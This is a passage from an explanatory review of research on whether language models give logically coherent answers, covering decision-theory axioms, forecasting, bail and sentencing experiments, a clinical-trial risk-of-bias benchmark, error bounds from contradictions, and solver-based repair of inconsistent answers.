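*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families on all four axioms. Models complied more when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that economic experiments on models without reasoning have no sound basis, because those models often fail even these basic requirements.

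They then studied the choices of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail. When the odds were known, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. But it asked less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it, the reverse of the usual human pattern. A trader could exploit this by buying the object from the model at the low price and selling it back at the high one. The model also required less extra money the longer it had to wait for a payment, a mistake that a larger version with 8 billion parameters did not make.

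Emotional prompts changed the model's choices a great deal but lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. When told to act as if it felt mild fear, the model refused every gamble. A model's preferences can evidently change completely while it remains almost as coherent as before, so a tester who runs every check under one prompt would miss the change. For a hospital, that change could matter more than the small loss of coherence.

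### When is it reasonable to break an axiom?

Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one box contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first box, whichever colour wins the prize. They act as if red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second box, although the chances must add up to 100%. No single set of probabilities explains this, so people who choose this way would fail the Echenique–Saito test.

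But this kind of caution can be sensible. A doctor might prefer a drug with a known complication rate of 35% to a new one whose rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Andrews accepts that some people may want a model to behave this way, and replies that testers can use weaker axioms. Under "maxmin" expected utility, for example, the agent judges each option by the worst probability in a range. The doctor would treat the new drug's rate as 50% and choose the old one. Economists can now test such theories on a finite set of choices, and have done so with human investors.

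Expected utility can also be too strict about context. A dollar may be worth more to a person when they are ill than when they are healthy, and one version of Echenique and Saito's test allows for this. A model might reasonably choose differently as a hospital's purchasing manager than as a patient's adviser. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role.

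The more behaviour a standard allows, the less we learn when a model passes. Yamin and colleagues let the value of a diagnosis depend only on whether the patient is ill. If every detail about the patient could change the model's preferences, any set of decisions would count as rational and no model could fail the test. But under their restriction, a doctor who is more cautious with older patients at the same stated risk could fail, if age is more predictive of illness than the stated probabilities reflect. The result would then wrongly suggest that the doctor had left out a belief, when the doctor's preferences were what differed.

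## What have coherence tests found in law, medicine and other expert judgement?

Negation and implication apply in every subject, but expert fields add their own rules. For example, a longer criminal record should not make a defendant more likely to get bail, and under published rules, each set of findings about a clinical trial leads to one reliability rating. Checking answers for consistency with such rules requires no answer key, so it is especially useful in fields where experts dispute the right decision or nobody learns it for years.

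| Field | What the tester changes | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Gives each player the other's position | The evaluations match |
| Sport | Asks about a later year | The 100-metre world record is no slower |
| Bail | Adds a crime to the defendant's record | Bail is no more likely |
| Sentencing | Alters a fact that the law ignores | The sentence stays the same |
| Accident claims | Moves the accident to another state | The applicable law changes, if location decides it |
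| Reviews of clinical trials | Nothing | The rating follows from the model's own findings |

The last four depend on someone's reading of the law or the guidance, so the check itself can be mistaken or open to dispute.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2023. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now very old, so the design of the experiments matters more than the models' scores.

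Their chess experiments relied on rules that a beginner can check. Besides the rotated boards described earlier, they compared Leela Chess Zero's evaluations before and after a move, using 400,000 positions for each check. When a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning, but the evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of these positions. When the move was the engine's own recommendation, the evaluation shifted that much in 19.5% of positions. Large errors were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then lowered the chance to 0% after Black made it.

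Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the worst positions found so far, found fewer small errors than random sampling but up to nine times as many of the largest ones. A court or hospital that tests a model on randomly chosen cases could miss its worst failures in the same way.

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues used 380 questions with 1,220 variants. One check asked for the same quantity in five different years. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest, for example, cannot fall. Another used Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

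| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it is because Bayes' rule is scored more strictly. The score is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of only 0.04 reaches the threshold, whereas the probabilities in a negation pair must sum to at least 0.2 more or less than 1. But both models faced the same threshold, and GPT-4 improved much less on this check than on the others. Noise was not the main cause of the paraphrase failures, since asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it.

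The bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real suspects, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate a program that predicts reoffending. Fluri and colleagues made ten variants of each suspect by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 suspects (5%) but approved it for a variant of the same suspect with a worse record. Each suspect allowed several comparisons, so the rate per comparison was probably lower. Fluri and colleagues attribute the fairly low rate to the simple data, because a model given only a few facts about each person can apply a simple and mostly consistent rule.

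Another test used longer case files and found more inconsistency. A small language model read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the state had violated someone's rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

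### Facts that should and should not change a verdict

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases. Legal experts listed 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's gender or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers altered one characteristic at a time in up to 1,100 cases and asked the models for a sentence. They left out cases where the characteristic could be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is to a charge of taking bribes.

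At temperature zero, these changes altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. That figure includes noise, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether the sentences moved in a consistent direction. For 14 of 15 models, they did so more often than chance would explain. Where gender made a difference, the models were generally more lenient towards women, as human courts are. The less consistent models showed fewer significant biases, probably because their noise hid them. Testing only for consistency would therefore miss much of the unfairness. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason before answering, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

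A model that gave every defendant the same sentence would pass all of these checks. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds tests in which a legally decisive fact changes and the answer has to change too. For example, an intentional act becomes a negligent one, or new facts support self-defence. On the paper's measure of whether the list of applicable statutes changed when it should, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1. It had particular trouble with similar offences, such as theft and fraud. In cases involving such offences, it selected exactly the right statutes 59% of the time, and its most common mistake was to leave one out.

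Reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for these tests. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case fixed, replaced the legal authority cited for the verdict with an unrelated one, and tracked how the verdict developed in the model's internal states. They found that a model's citation of a statute or precedent is weak evidence that its verdict depends on it. Citations from larger models were no better as evidence.

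### How do human judges compare?

Current models can be much more consistent than human judges on a well-defined legal question. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. A passenger was severely injured in a car accident, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. Nebraska has no cap, so the passenger would receive $750,000 under its law.

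The experiment varied where the accident happened, which court heard the case, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They always lived in the state where the accident did *not* happen, so changing the court should reverse the answer, but changing which of them was more sympathetic should not affect it.

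GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. The judges gave it 52% of the time. They did better under Wyoming's fixed rule (about 77%) than under South Dakota's looser standard (45%), with each version weighted equally. Dislike of the cap might explain their errors, but sympathy for one side doesn't. The judges applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, though it was the intended choice in 46%.

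This baseline describes judges as a group, whereas GPT-5's runs all came from one model. Each judge saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, and two judges who disagreed could each have had a coherent view of the law. The comparison still matters to the people in the case, who usually can't choose their judge.

It is also unclear whether the judges were wrong. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the state where both people live, because standards are meant to leave room for discretion. If they are right, some of the judges' departures were legitimate, and GPT-5's perfect score under that standard partly reflects a rigid reading of the law.

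*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) raises a similar doubt. It compared how GPT-4o, 31 federal judges and a group of law students handled an appeal in a war crimes case. The model and the students tended to follow precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges gave precedent little weight and were more lenient towards a defendant who had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation than towards one who mocked the tribunal. The experiment treats the difference between the two defendants as legally irrelevant. But a judge could argue that remorse is evidence of what the defendant intended at the time, and intent is an element of the crime. If so, the judges' apparent inconsistency might be a response to a relevant fact.

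Court records are even harder to interpret than experiments. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. It also cites a well-known finding that parole decisions varied with the judges' meal breaks, and a rebuttal that attributes much of this pattern to the non-random order of the cases. A tester can avoid this problem by changing one fact in an otherwise identical file, and can repeat the test on a model thousands of times.

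### Questions on which experts disagree

The Virginia Supreme Court once removed a judge from office for settling a custody case by tossing a coin. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that language models' answers to legal questions also depend partly on chance. The researchers took 500 cases in which a panel of US appeal judges had disagreed about who should win. A language model summarised the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models each question 20 times, in identical wording and at temperature zero.

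Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on different runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 50.4%. All three are old models. The measure is strict, because a single different answer in 20 runs makes a question count as unstable. If a model had a 5% chance of choosing the other side on each run, 64% of its questions would count as unstable, even though any two runs would conflict less than 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers to many of their unstable questions.

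A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. According to *Caveat Lector* (2024), some legal questions have several defensible answers, and different lawyers would give different ones. Naming both sides as the winner still violates coherence, and the losing side would have reason to complain that chance had decided the case. But on questions like these, the contradiction is poor evidence that the model reasons badly. A better test would include cases on which the judges were unanimous. If a model contradicted itself only where judges disagree, its contradictions would reflect uncertainty in the law, and it could report a probability instead of picking a winner.

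A model can also be very consistent on a question to which no answer is clearly right. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other party would receive full compensation. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. A client's advice would therefore depend almost entirely on which of the two models they consulted.

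Expert disagreement can't excuse a model's wrong or inconsistent answers when the correct answer follows from the numbers in the question. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) asked six older models about a disease that affects 5 people in 1,000. The test for it detects every case but also gives a positive result for 15% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 149 healthy people and 5 sick people would test positive, so someone with a positive result has roughly a 3% chance of having the disease. A Llama model answered 85% the first time and 5% the second. GPT-4 was much more consistent, answering 25% and then 26%, but both answers were far too high.

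### Rating clinical trials by published rules

Medicine has some procedures that spell out how findings lead to a conclusion. Before reviewers rely on a clinical trial, they assess its risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its conduct or reporting distorted the result. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses a procedure called RoB 2. Reviewers answer "signalling questions" in five areas, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Rules then turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each area. The overall rating is generally the worst of the five.

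*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark built around this procedure. Its main part contains 626 assessments from 201 trials, with 22 signalling questions in each. The model answers the questions and gives its own ratings. A program then applies the rules to the model's answers and compares the resulting ratings with the model's own.

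Some questions apply only after a particular answer to an earlier one, and the benchmark also checks whether the model answers "not applicable" exactly when that condition isn't met. In the table, the middle five columns show how often the model's rating matched the one derived from its own answers. The last column shows the share of assessments with no violations at any stage.

| Model | Prerequisites met | Randomisation | Departures from planned treatment | Missing data | Measurement | Selective reporting | No violations |
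|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 95% | 58% | 88% | 97% | 99% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 93% | 50% | 91% | 97% | 89% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 89% | 55% | 88% | 86% | 78% | 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 81% | 48% | 81% | 96% | 87% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 92% | 72% | 73% | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| Baichuan M3 | 94% | 90% | 35% | 84% | 89% | 64% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 88% | 49% | 41% | 30% | 48% | 1% |
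| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 92% | 47% | 19% | 72% | 77% | 1% |
| Baichuan M2 | 86% | 83% | 42% | 50% | 65% | 45% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 91% | 23% | 46% | 64% | 77% | 0% |

In the final step, all ten models matched the overall rating to the worst area at least 94% of the time. The two Baichuan models, designed for medicine, did worse than the best general-purpose ones.

The strongest models probably do well on prerequisites because each question states its own condition, such as "If no or probably no to 3.2", so the model only has to check one or two earlier answers. To rate an area, it has to combine as many as seven answers using a decision map that the questions don't contain. It may instead rate the area from a general impression of the trial. In the published examples, at least, the answers and the rating appear in the same reply, so separate calls don't explain the mismatch between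 them.

Huang and colleagues describe the drop from 99% to 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro as errors compounding from one stage to the next. Independent failures in the five areas would explain the drop just as well. If the failures were independent, the model would match the rules in all five areas 47% of the time, which was also the actual figure. Most of the loss comes from one area, departures from planned treatment. For the other four, the same calculation gives a full match in about 81% of assessments.

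The benchmark's rules also look doubtful in that area. In one published example, the patients and staff knew who was receiving which treatment, but nobody departed from the planned treatment because of the trial, and the analysis was appropriate. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the risk as low. The benchmark counts this as a violation because its map assigns "some concerns" to this combination. Under Cochrane's official guidance, however, the combination appears to be low risk. If so, the model was right, and an unknown share of the failures in this column are errors in the benchmark.

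In another example, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated four of the five areas as "some concerns" and the trial as high risk overall. The benchmark accepts only "some concerns" as the overall rating here, although Huang and colleagues note that the official procedure allows a worse one when several areas raise concerns. The official rules also only propose a rating for each area, which a human reviewer may overrule for a good reason. A fairer test would ask the model to justify any departure from the rules and count only the unjustified ones.

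A separate part of the benchmark compares models with experts, using 1,048 ratings made under an older version of the procedure, which required reviewers to quote the sentences behind each rating. Depending on the model, 32% to 48% of all answers matched the expert's rating but cited substantially different sentences. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", but the label can be unfair. In their example, the question is whether missing data biased the result. The expert cited a sentence giving the number of patients the researchers planned to recruit. The model cited two others, including one on how the researchers handled missing data, and these seem at least as relevant. When a model cited nearly the same sentences as the expert, it still gave a different rating 19% to 40% of the time, which is harder to excuse.

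Huang and colleagues ran each model once at temperature zero, so the scores include any remaining noise between runs. They give no comparable figures for human reviewers, so we don't know whether a 45% rate of violation-free assessments is poor by human standards.

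## Does coherence show that a model's answers are correct?

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, so counting contradictions gives a minimum error rate. But a model's answers can all be wrong without contradicting each other, so the absence of contradictions doesn't show that the answers are correct.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a tester asks a model about 100 statements and their negations and gets 200 answers. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so if the model says "yes" to both or "no" to both, one of those two answers is wrong. If this happens in 20 pairs, at least 20 of the 200 answers, or 10%, are wrong.

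The true error rate can be much higher. Let $v$ be the share of pairs with a contradiction and $w$ the share in which both answers are wrong. The first kind of pair contains one error and the second contains two, so the share of wrong answers is

$$e=\frac{v}{2}+w$$

The negation check measures $v$ but not $w$, which can be anything from 0 to $1-v$. The error rate is therefore between 10% and 90% if 20% of pairs contain contradictions, and between 0% and 100% if none do.

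We can apply the bound to data from *Beyond Calibration*, which used 480 negation pairs about how to label a text, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Going by its token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both halves of 196 pairs and "yes" to both halves of 4, so at least 200 of its 960 answers were wrong (20.8%). Going by the probabilities it stated, it contradicted itself in only 57 pairs, so at least 5.9% of its answers were wrong. For Jev, the model built for structured decisions, the minimum error rate is 3.3%. Yet the label that Jev rated most probable differed from the reference label on 36% of the texts. People disagree about many of these texts, so not every mismatch is a clear mistake, but 36% is still far above the 3.3% minimum.

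The bound extends to larger question families. The true answers are coherent, so a family contains at least as many errors as the smallest number of answer changes that would make it coherent. In the warfarin example at the start, changing one of the three answers is enough, so violations in 30% of such triples would guarantee only that at least 10% of the answers are wrong.

Incoherent probabilities must also contain errors, because the true probabilities are coherent. The guaranteed profit in the linear program equals the distance from the model's forecast to the nearest coherent one, so the forecast is at least that far from the true probabilities. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of about 0.20 on Andrews and Sarkar's stock questions. The largest error among its 14 probabilities therefore averaged at least about 20 percentage points, whatever the true probabilities were.

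### Errors that match

How strongly a low contradiction rate indicates accuracy depends on whether a model that misjudges a statement also tends to misjudge its negation. If the two errors were independent, contradictions in 20% of pairs would imply an error rate of about 11%, barely above the 10% minimum, and both answers would be wrong in only about 1% of pairs.

Real errors match far more often than independent errors would. In the logic tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best model gave conflicting answers to 20.8% of pairs of equivalent problems. If its errors were independent, that rate would imply that both answers were wrong in the same way about 1.4% of the time, but the actual figure across the six models was 14% to 22%. We should expect this if a model makes the same mistake on a problem however the tester words it. A more coherent model may therefore make fewer errors, but the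 test will miss a larger share of them.

With probabilities, we can calculate exactly how much of the error a negation check detects. Let a model give $a$ to P and $b$ to not-P, let $g=a+b-1$ be the gap, and let $y$ be 1 if P turns out true and 0 otherwise. The nearest coherent forecast for P is $p=(a+1-b)/2$, and the average Brier score of the two forecasts is

$$(p-y)^2+\frac{g^2}{4}$$

Only the second term depends on the incoherence. In the GPT-5.1 forecasts that Yuan and colleagues studied, the Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, for an average of 0.164. The mean squared gap was 0.047, so incoherence contributed about 0.012, or 7% of the total. Although these forecasts were quite incoherent, the other 93% came from errors that the two forecasts in each pair shared and from the unpredictability of the events, which the check did not detect.

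### Coherent answers that are false or useless

Suppose a hospital's software gives a model the wrong patient's record. The model's answers about medicines, allergies and past operations are all true of the other patient, so they are consistent with each other and pass every coherence check. Staff could find the mistake by looking at the patient's wristband, but not by asking the model more questions about the same record.

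A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass coherence checks. One that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, though it fails the conditional probability check. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world, which is probably true, but that model can be worthless. A forecaster that treats every basic question as an independent coin toss gives 0.5 to P, 0.25 to "P and Q", 0.75 to "P or Q", and 0.5 to "Q if P". It passes all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks and needs to understand only words like "and", "or" and "not". *Beyond Calibration* gives a similar example for its own tests, in which a system answers 1/3 whenever asked if one of three labels applies and 2/3 whenever asked if it doesn't.

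Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model questions that take two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The model can't be more likely to get the whole question right than to get the second step right when given the first answer. Its stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%, and it matched the model's actual accuracy very poorly.

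Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. This measure broke the rule on 31% of questions, more often than stated confidence did, although some of those violations are probably noise from using only 16 samples. Yet it was much better calibrated, and it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 82.5% of the time, compared with less than 60% for stated confidence. A different check did reveal the problem with stated confidence. The model reported near-certainty in several different answers to the same question, so its confidence in them added up to far more than 100%.

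Training can produce coherent falsehoods as well. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on data containing errors. When the errors were random, the largest model put 59% of the probability on the correct answer and the rest on the possible errors. When the errors all followed one false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Random errors conflict with one another, which gives the truth an advantage it doesn't have over a consistent mistake. These models had at most 86 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones, but textbooks and web pages also contain systematic errors.

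A well-organised explanation doesn't show that an answer is correct either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam, and adding a red herring to the questions made their answers less accurate. Their explanations remained as coherent as before, and when the researchers repeated the questions, the answers were about as stable as before.

### Are more coherent forecasters more accurate?

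A coherence score could still be evidence of accuracy, though not proof, if models that contradict themselves less also tend to be right more often. Paleka and colleagues tested this with 15 forecasters, built from nine 2024 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared each forecaster's average coherence violation with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

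| Check | Arbitrage, forecasting sites | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chain of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
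| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two checks on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions and with both metrics, which is encouraging. But 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for individual checks, so it probably overstates the true correlation. The expected evidence check also uses conditional probabilities, and its results range from −0.11 to 0.77.

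The small number of forecasters is the bigger problem. Paleka and colleagues excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This was fair, because very poor forecasters would have made the correlation look stronger, but it left at most 14 forecasters. Even if these were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.13 to 0.87. They aren't independent, because several are the same model with a different prompt. The negative correlations are just as uncertain, so they are no reason to think that coherence makes forecasts worse.

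General ability could also explain much of the link. A stronger model tends to be better at both logic and forecasting, so the two would go together even if neither affected the other. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also correlated the Brier score with each model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that doesn't test forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The combined arbitrage metric's correlations with the Brier score were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, while the frequentist metric's were higher still, at 0.85 and 0.66. To show that coherence predicts accuracy beyond what general ability does, a tester would need many models of similar general ability that differ in coherence.

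Difficulty causes the same problem when we choose which of one model's answers to trust. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 200 tasks. It measured agreement between runs rather than logical coherence, but the same statistical reasoning applies. Agents that behaved consistently were right more often overall, partly because easy tasks produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. On the 36 hardest tasks, the pattern reversed for three of the four models. Of the 61 consistent cases on these tasks, 52 were marked incorrect, and the paper classifies about 70% of those as genuine commitments to a wrong answer.

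### Results from newer models

In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link among their 15 newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. This is the best replication so far, and it uses every logical relation among the 14 events instead of a few chosen checks.

Part of the correlation still follows from arithmetic alone, and that part doesn't show that coherent models know more about stocks. All 15 Brier scores fell between 0.197 and 0.216. By the formula above, a gap of 0.2 on negation pairs adds 0.01 to a model's score, about half of that range. Some of the models also had training data from after the test dates, which may have improved their accuracy scores.

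A cleaner test keeps the same underlying model, changes its accuracy and measures whether its coherence changes too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* comes close to this. After Qwen3-8B was trained on the outcomes of past events, its coherence violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric and 4% on the frequentist metric, although the training didn't target coherence. These improvements are modest, and the model did worse on the negation check.

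Coherence may also become less useful for judging accuracy as models improve. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on two coherence checks, one on mutually exclusive outcomes and one on chains such as "above $220,000" implying "above $200,000". Researchers can't use a check that nearly every model passes to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

### What happens when a developer optimises for the check

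Passing a coherence check is evidence that a model is accurate only if accurate models pass more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose that half of all models are accurate, and that 80% of accurate models pass a check but only 20% of inaccurate ones do. A model that passes then has an 80% chance of being accurate. Now suppose developers train every model on the check until 99% of both groups pass. A passing model then has a 50% chance of being accurate, the same as before the check, so passing is no longer evidence of accuracy.

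This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Paleka and colleagues warn about this problem. They built a system that corrected its forecasts to satisfy particular checks, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also lists the risk of gaming as a drawback of coherence benchmarks.

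GPT-5.1's forecasts show that making answers more coherent can make them less accurate. Yuan and colleagues removed every measured violation from the forecasts in two ways. Moving the probabilities to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts made the score 4.0% worse. Both sets of forecasts would get a perfect score on a coherence test. A third system, which they trained on outcomes with no penalty for incoherence, was the most accurate of the three but would rank last on that test. It improved the Brier score by 9.7% and still had about half of the original violations on negations and other sets of exclusive outcomes.

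Training a model to be more coherent doesn't have to make it less accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a model with a penalty for arbitrage and found that it also answered more factual questions correctly. But the training also included known answers, which accounted for some of the gain in coherence. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports no effective method for making a model's answers agree both with each other and with reality.

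Held-out checks, which nobody used in training or tuning, are a partial solution. If a model has learned only to make $F(P)$ and $F(\neg P)$ add up to 1, it will probably fail a check on conditional probabilities. The tester should also keep the held-out checks from anyone choosing prompts or picking the best of several models, since selection is a form of optimisation too. But the coin-toss forecaster would pass the held-out checks as easily as the others, and only data on what happened can expose it.

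### Where nobody knows the answer

Supporters of coherence tests argue that these tests matter most where no answer key exists. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, which testers could score immediately, without waiting for the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, which could not yet be tested for accuracy. They measured a guaranteed profit of 0.007 to 0.008 for these forecasts, compared with about 0.002 for next-day forecasts.

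However, nobody can confirm in these cases that coherence goes with accuracy. A tester has to assume that a correlation found on short-term questions will hold on long-term ones, and the evidence for that is poor. In Paleka and colleagues' results, the correlation for the negation check went from 0.60 to −0.36 between questions from forecasting sites and questions from news articles, even though both sets concerned events in the middle of 2024. The correlation could also disappear between questions about next month and questions about the next decade.

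The reply defeats only the inference from a good score to answers that are probably right, which does require a link between scores and accuracy. We can still infer from a contradiction that some answer is wrong, because that requires only logic, and this works as well for forecasts about 2036 as for forecasts about tomorrow. The conclusion may be weak, however. If the profit is 0.008, we know that at least one long-term forecast is off by 0.8 percentage points, but the forecasts could still be off by 30.

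In many fields, correct answers are hard to get, but a small sample of outcomes is enough to estimate a model's error rate. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 20% of negation pairs about patients' diagnoses. Those pairs need no checking, since each contains exactly one error. The hospital can confirm the diagnosis for a random sample of the other 80%. If the model was wrong on 15% of the sample, then $w$, the share of all pairs that are consistent but wrong, is about 12%, and the total error rate is about 10% + 12% = 22%. Courts can't do this for suspects a judge detains, because nobody finds out whether they would have come back to court.

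## Can coherence be enforced while a model is answering?

A developer can try to train a model to be coherent, for example with semantic loss, a training penalty for breaking logical rules. They can also leave the model unchanged and add software that compares its answers and corrects them before the user sees them. Most of this software uses a solver, a program that determines whether formal statements can all be true together, or finds the smallest change that makes them consistent. Solvers very rarely make logical mistakes, but they can't determine which of two conflicting answers is true, so they have to rely on the model's confidence or on rules written by people.

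### Repairing a set of answers

An early system, *BeliefBank* (2021), assigns a penalty for changing any of the model's answers and for breaking any logical rule. The penalty for changing an answer is larger if the model is confident in it. A solver then looks for the combination of answers with the lowest total penalty. The drawback is that people have to supply the rules by hand.

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the handwritten rules with a second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, works in four steps:

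1. The main model answers each question and gives a probability for its answer.
2. A small model turns each question and answer into a statement.
3. The second model looks for implications and contradictions between pairs of statements and gives its confidence in each link.
4. A solver picks the combination of answers with the highest score.

Every statement that a combination counts as true multiplies its score by the odds, $p/(1-p)$. Every broken link multiplies it by $1-c$, where $c$ is the confidence in the link. (The full system also has a setting for how far to trust the main model relative to the links.)

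Suppose a model gives "the patient takes warfarin" a probability of 0.95 and "the patient takes an anticoagulant" a probability of 0.4, so its answers are yes and no. Suppose also that the second model is 90% confident that the warfarin statement implies the other one. The third column shows the scores:

| Takes warfarin? | Takes an anticoagulant? | Score with 0.95 and 0.4 | Score with 0.6 and 0.05 |
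|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| yes | yes | 12.7 | 0.08 |
| no | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The original answers score 19 × 0.1 = 1.9. Changing the anticoagulant answer to yes raises the score to 19 × 0.67 = 12.7, so the solver makes that change. If the patient takes warfarin, the change corrects a dangerous error.

In the last column, the model is more confident in its wrong answer than in its right one, so the solver now changes the warfarin answer to no. If the patient does take warfarin, both answers end up wrong. The change also removes the contradiction, which was the only sign of a problem, so a hospital would need a record of every answer the solver changed.

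The links are also soft, so the solver can leave a contradiction in place. If the model gave 0.95 to taking warfarin and 0.05 to taking an anticoagulant, the original answers would score 1.9 and every alternative 1 or less. But suppose the model also gave 0.05 to a second consequence of taking warfarin, such as needing regular blood tests. Keeping all three answers would then score 0.19, while dropping warfarin would score 1, so two mistaken denials would be enough to overturn an answer with 95% confidence. Mitchell and colleagues noticed that statements with many consequences are vulnerable to this. They added a term that favours combinations in which a statement and its consequence are both true, which consistently improved their results.

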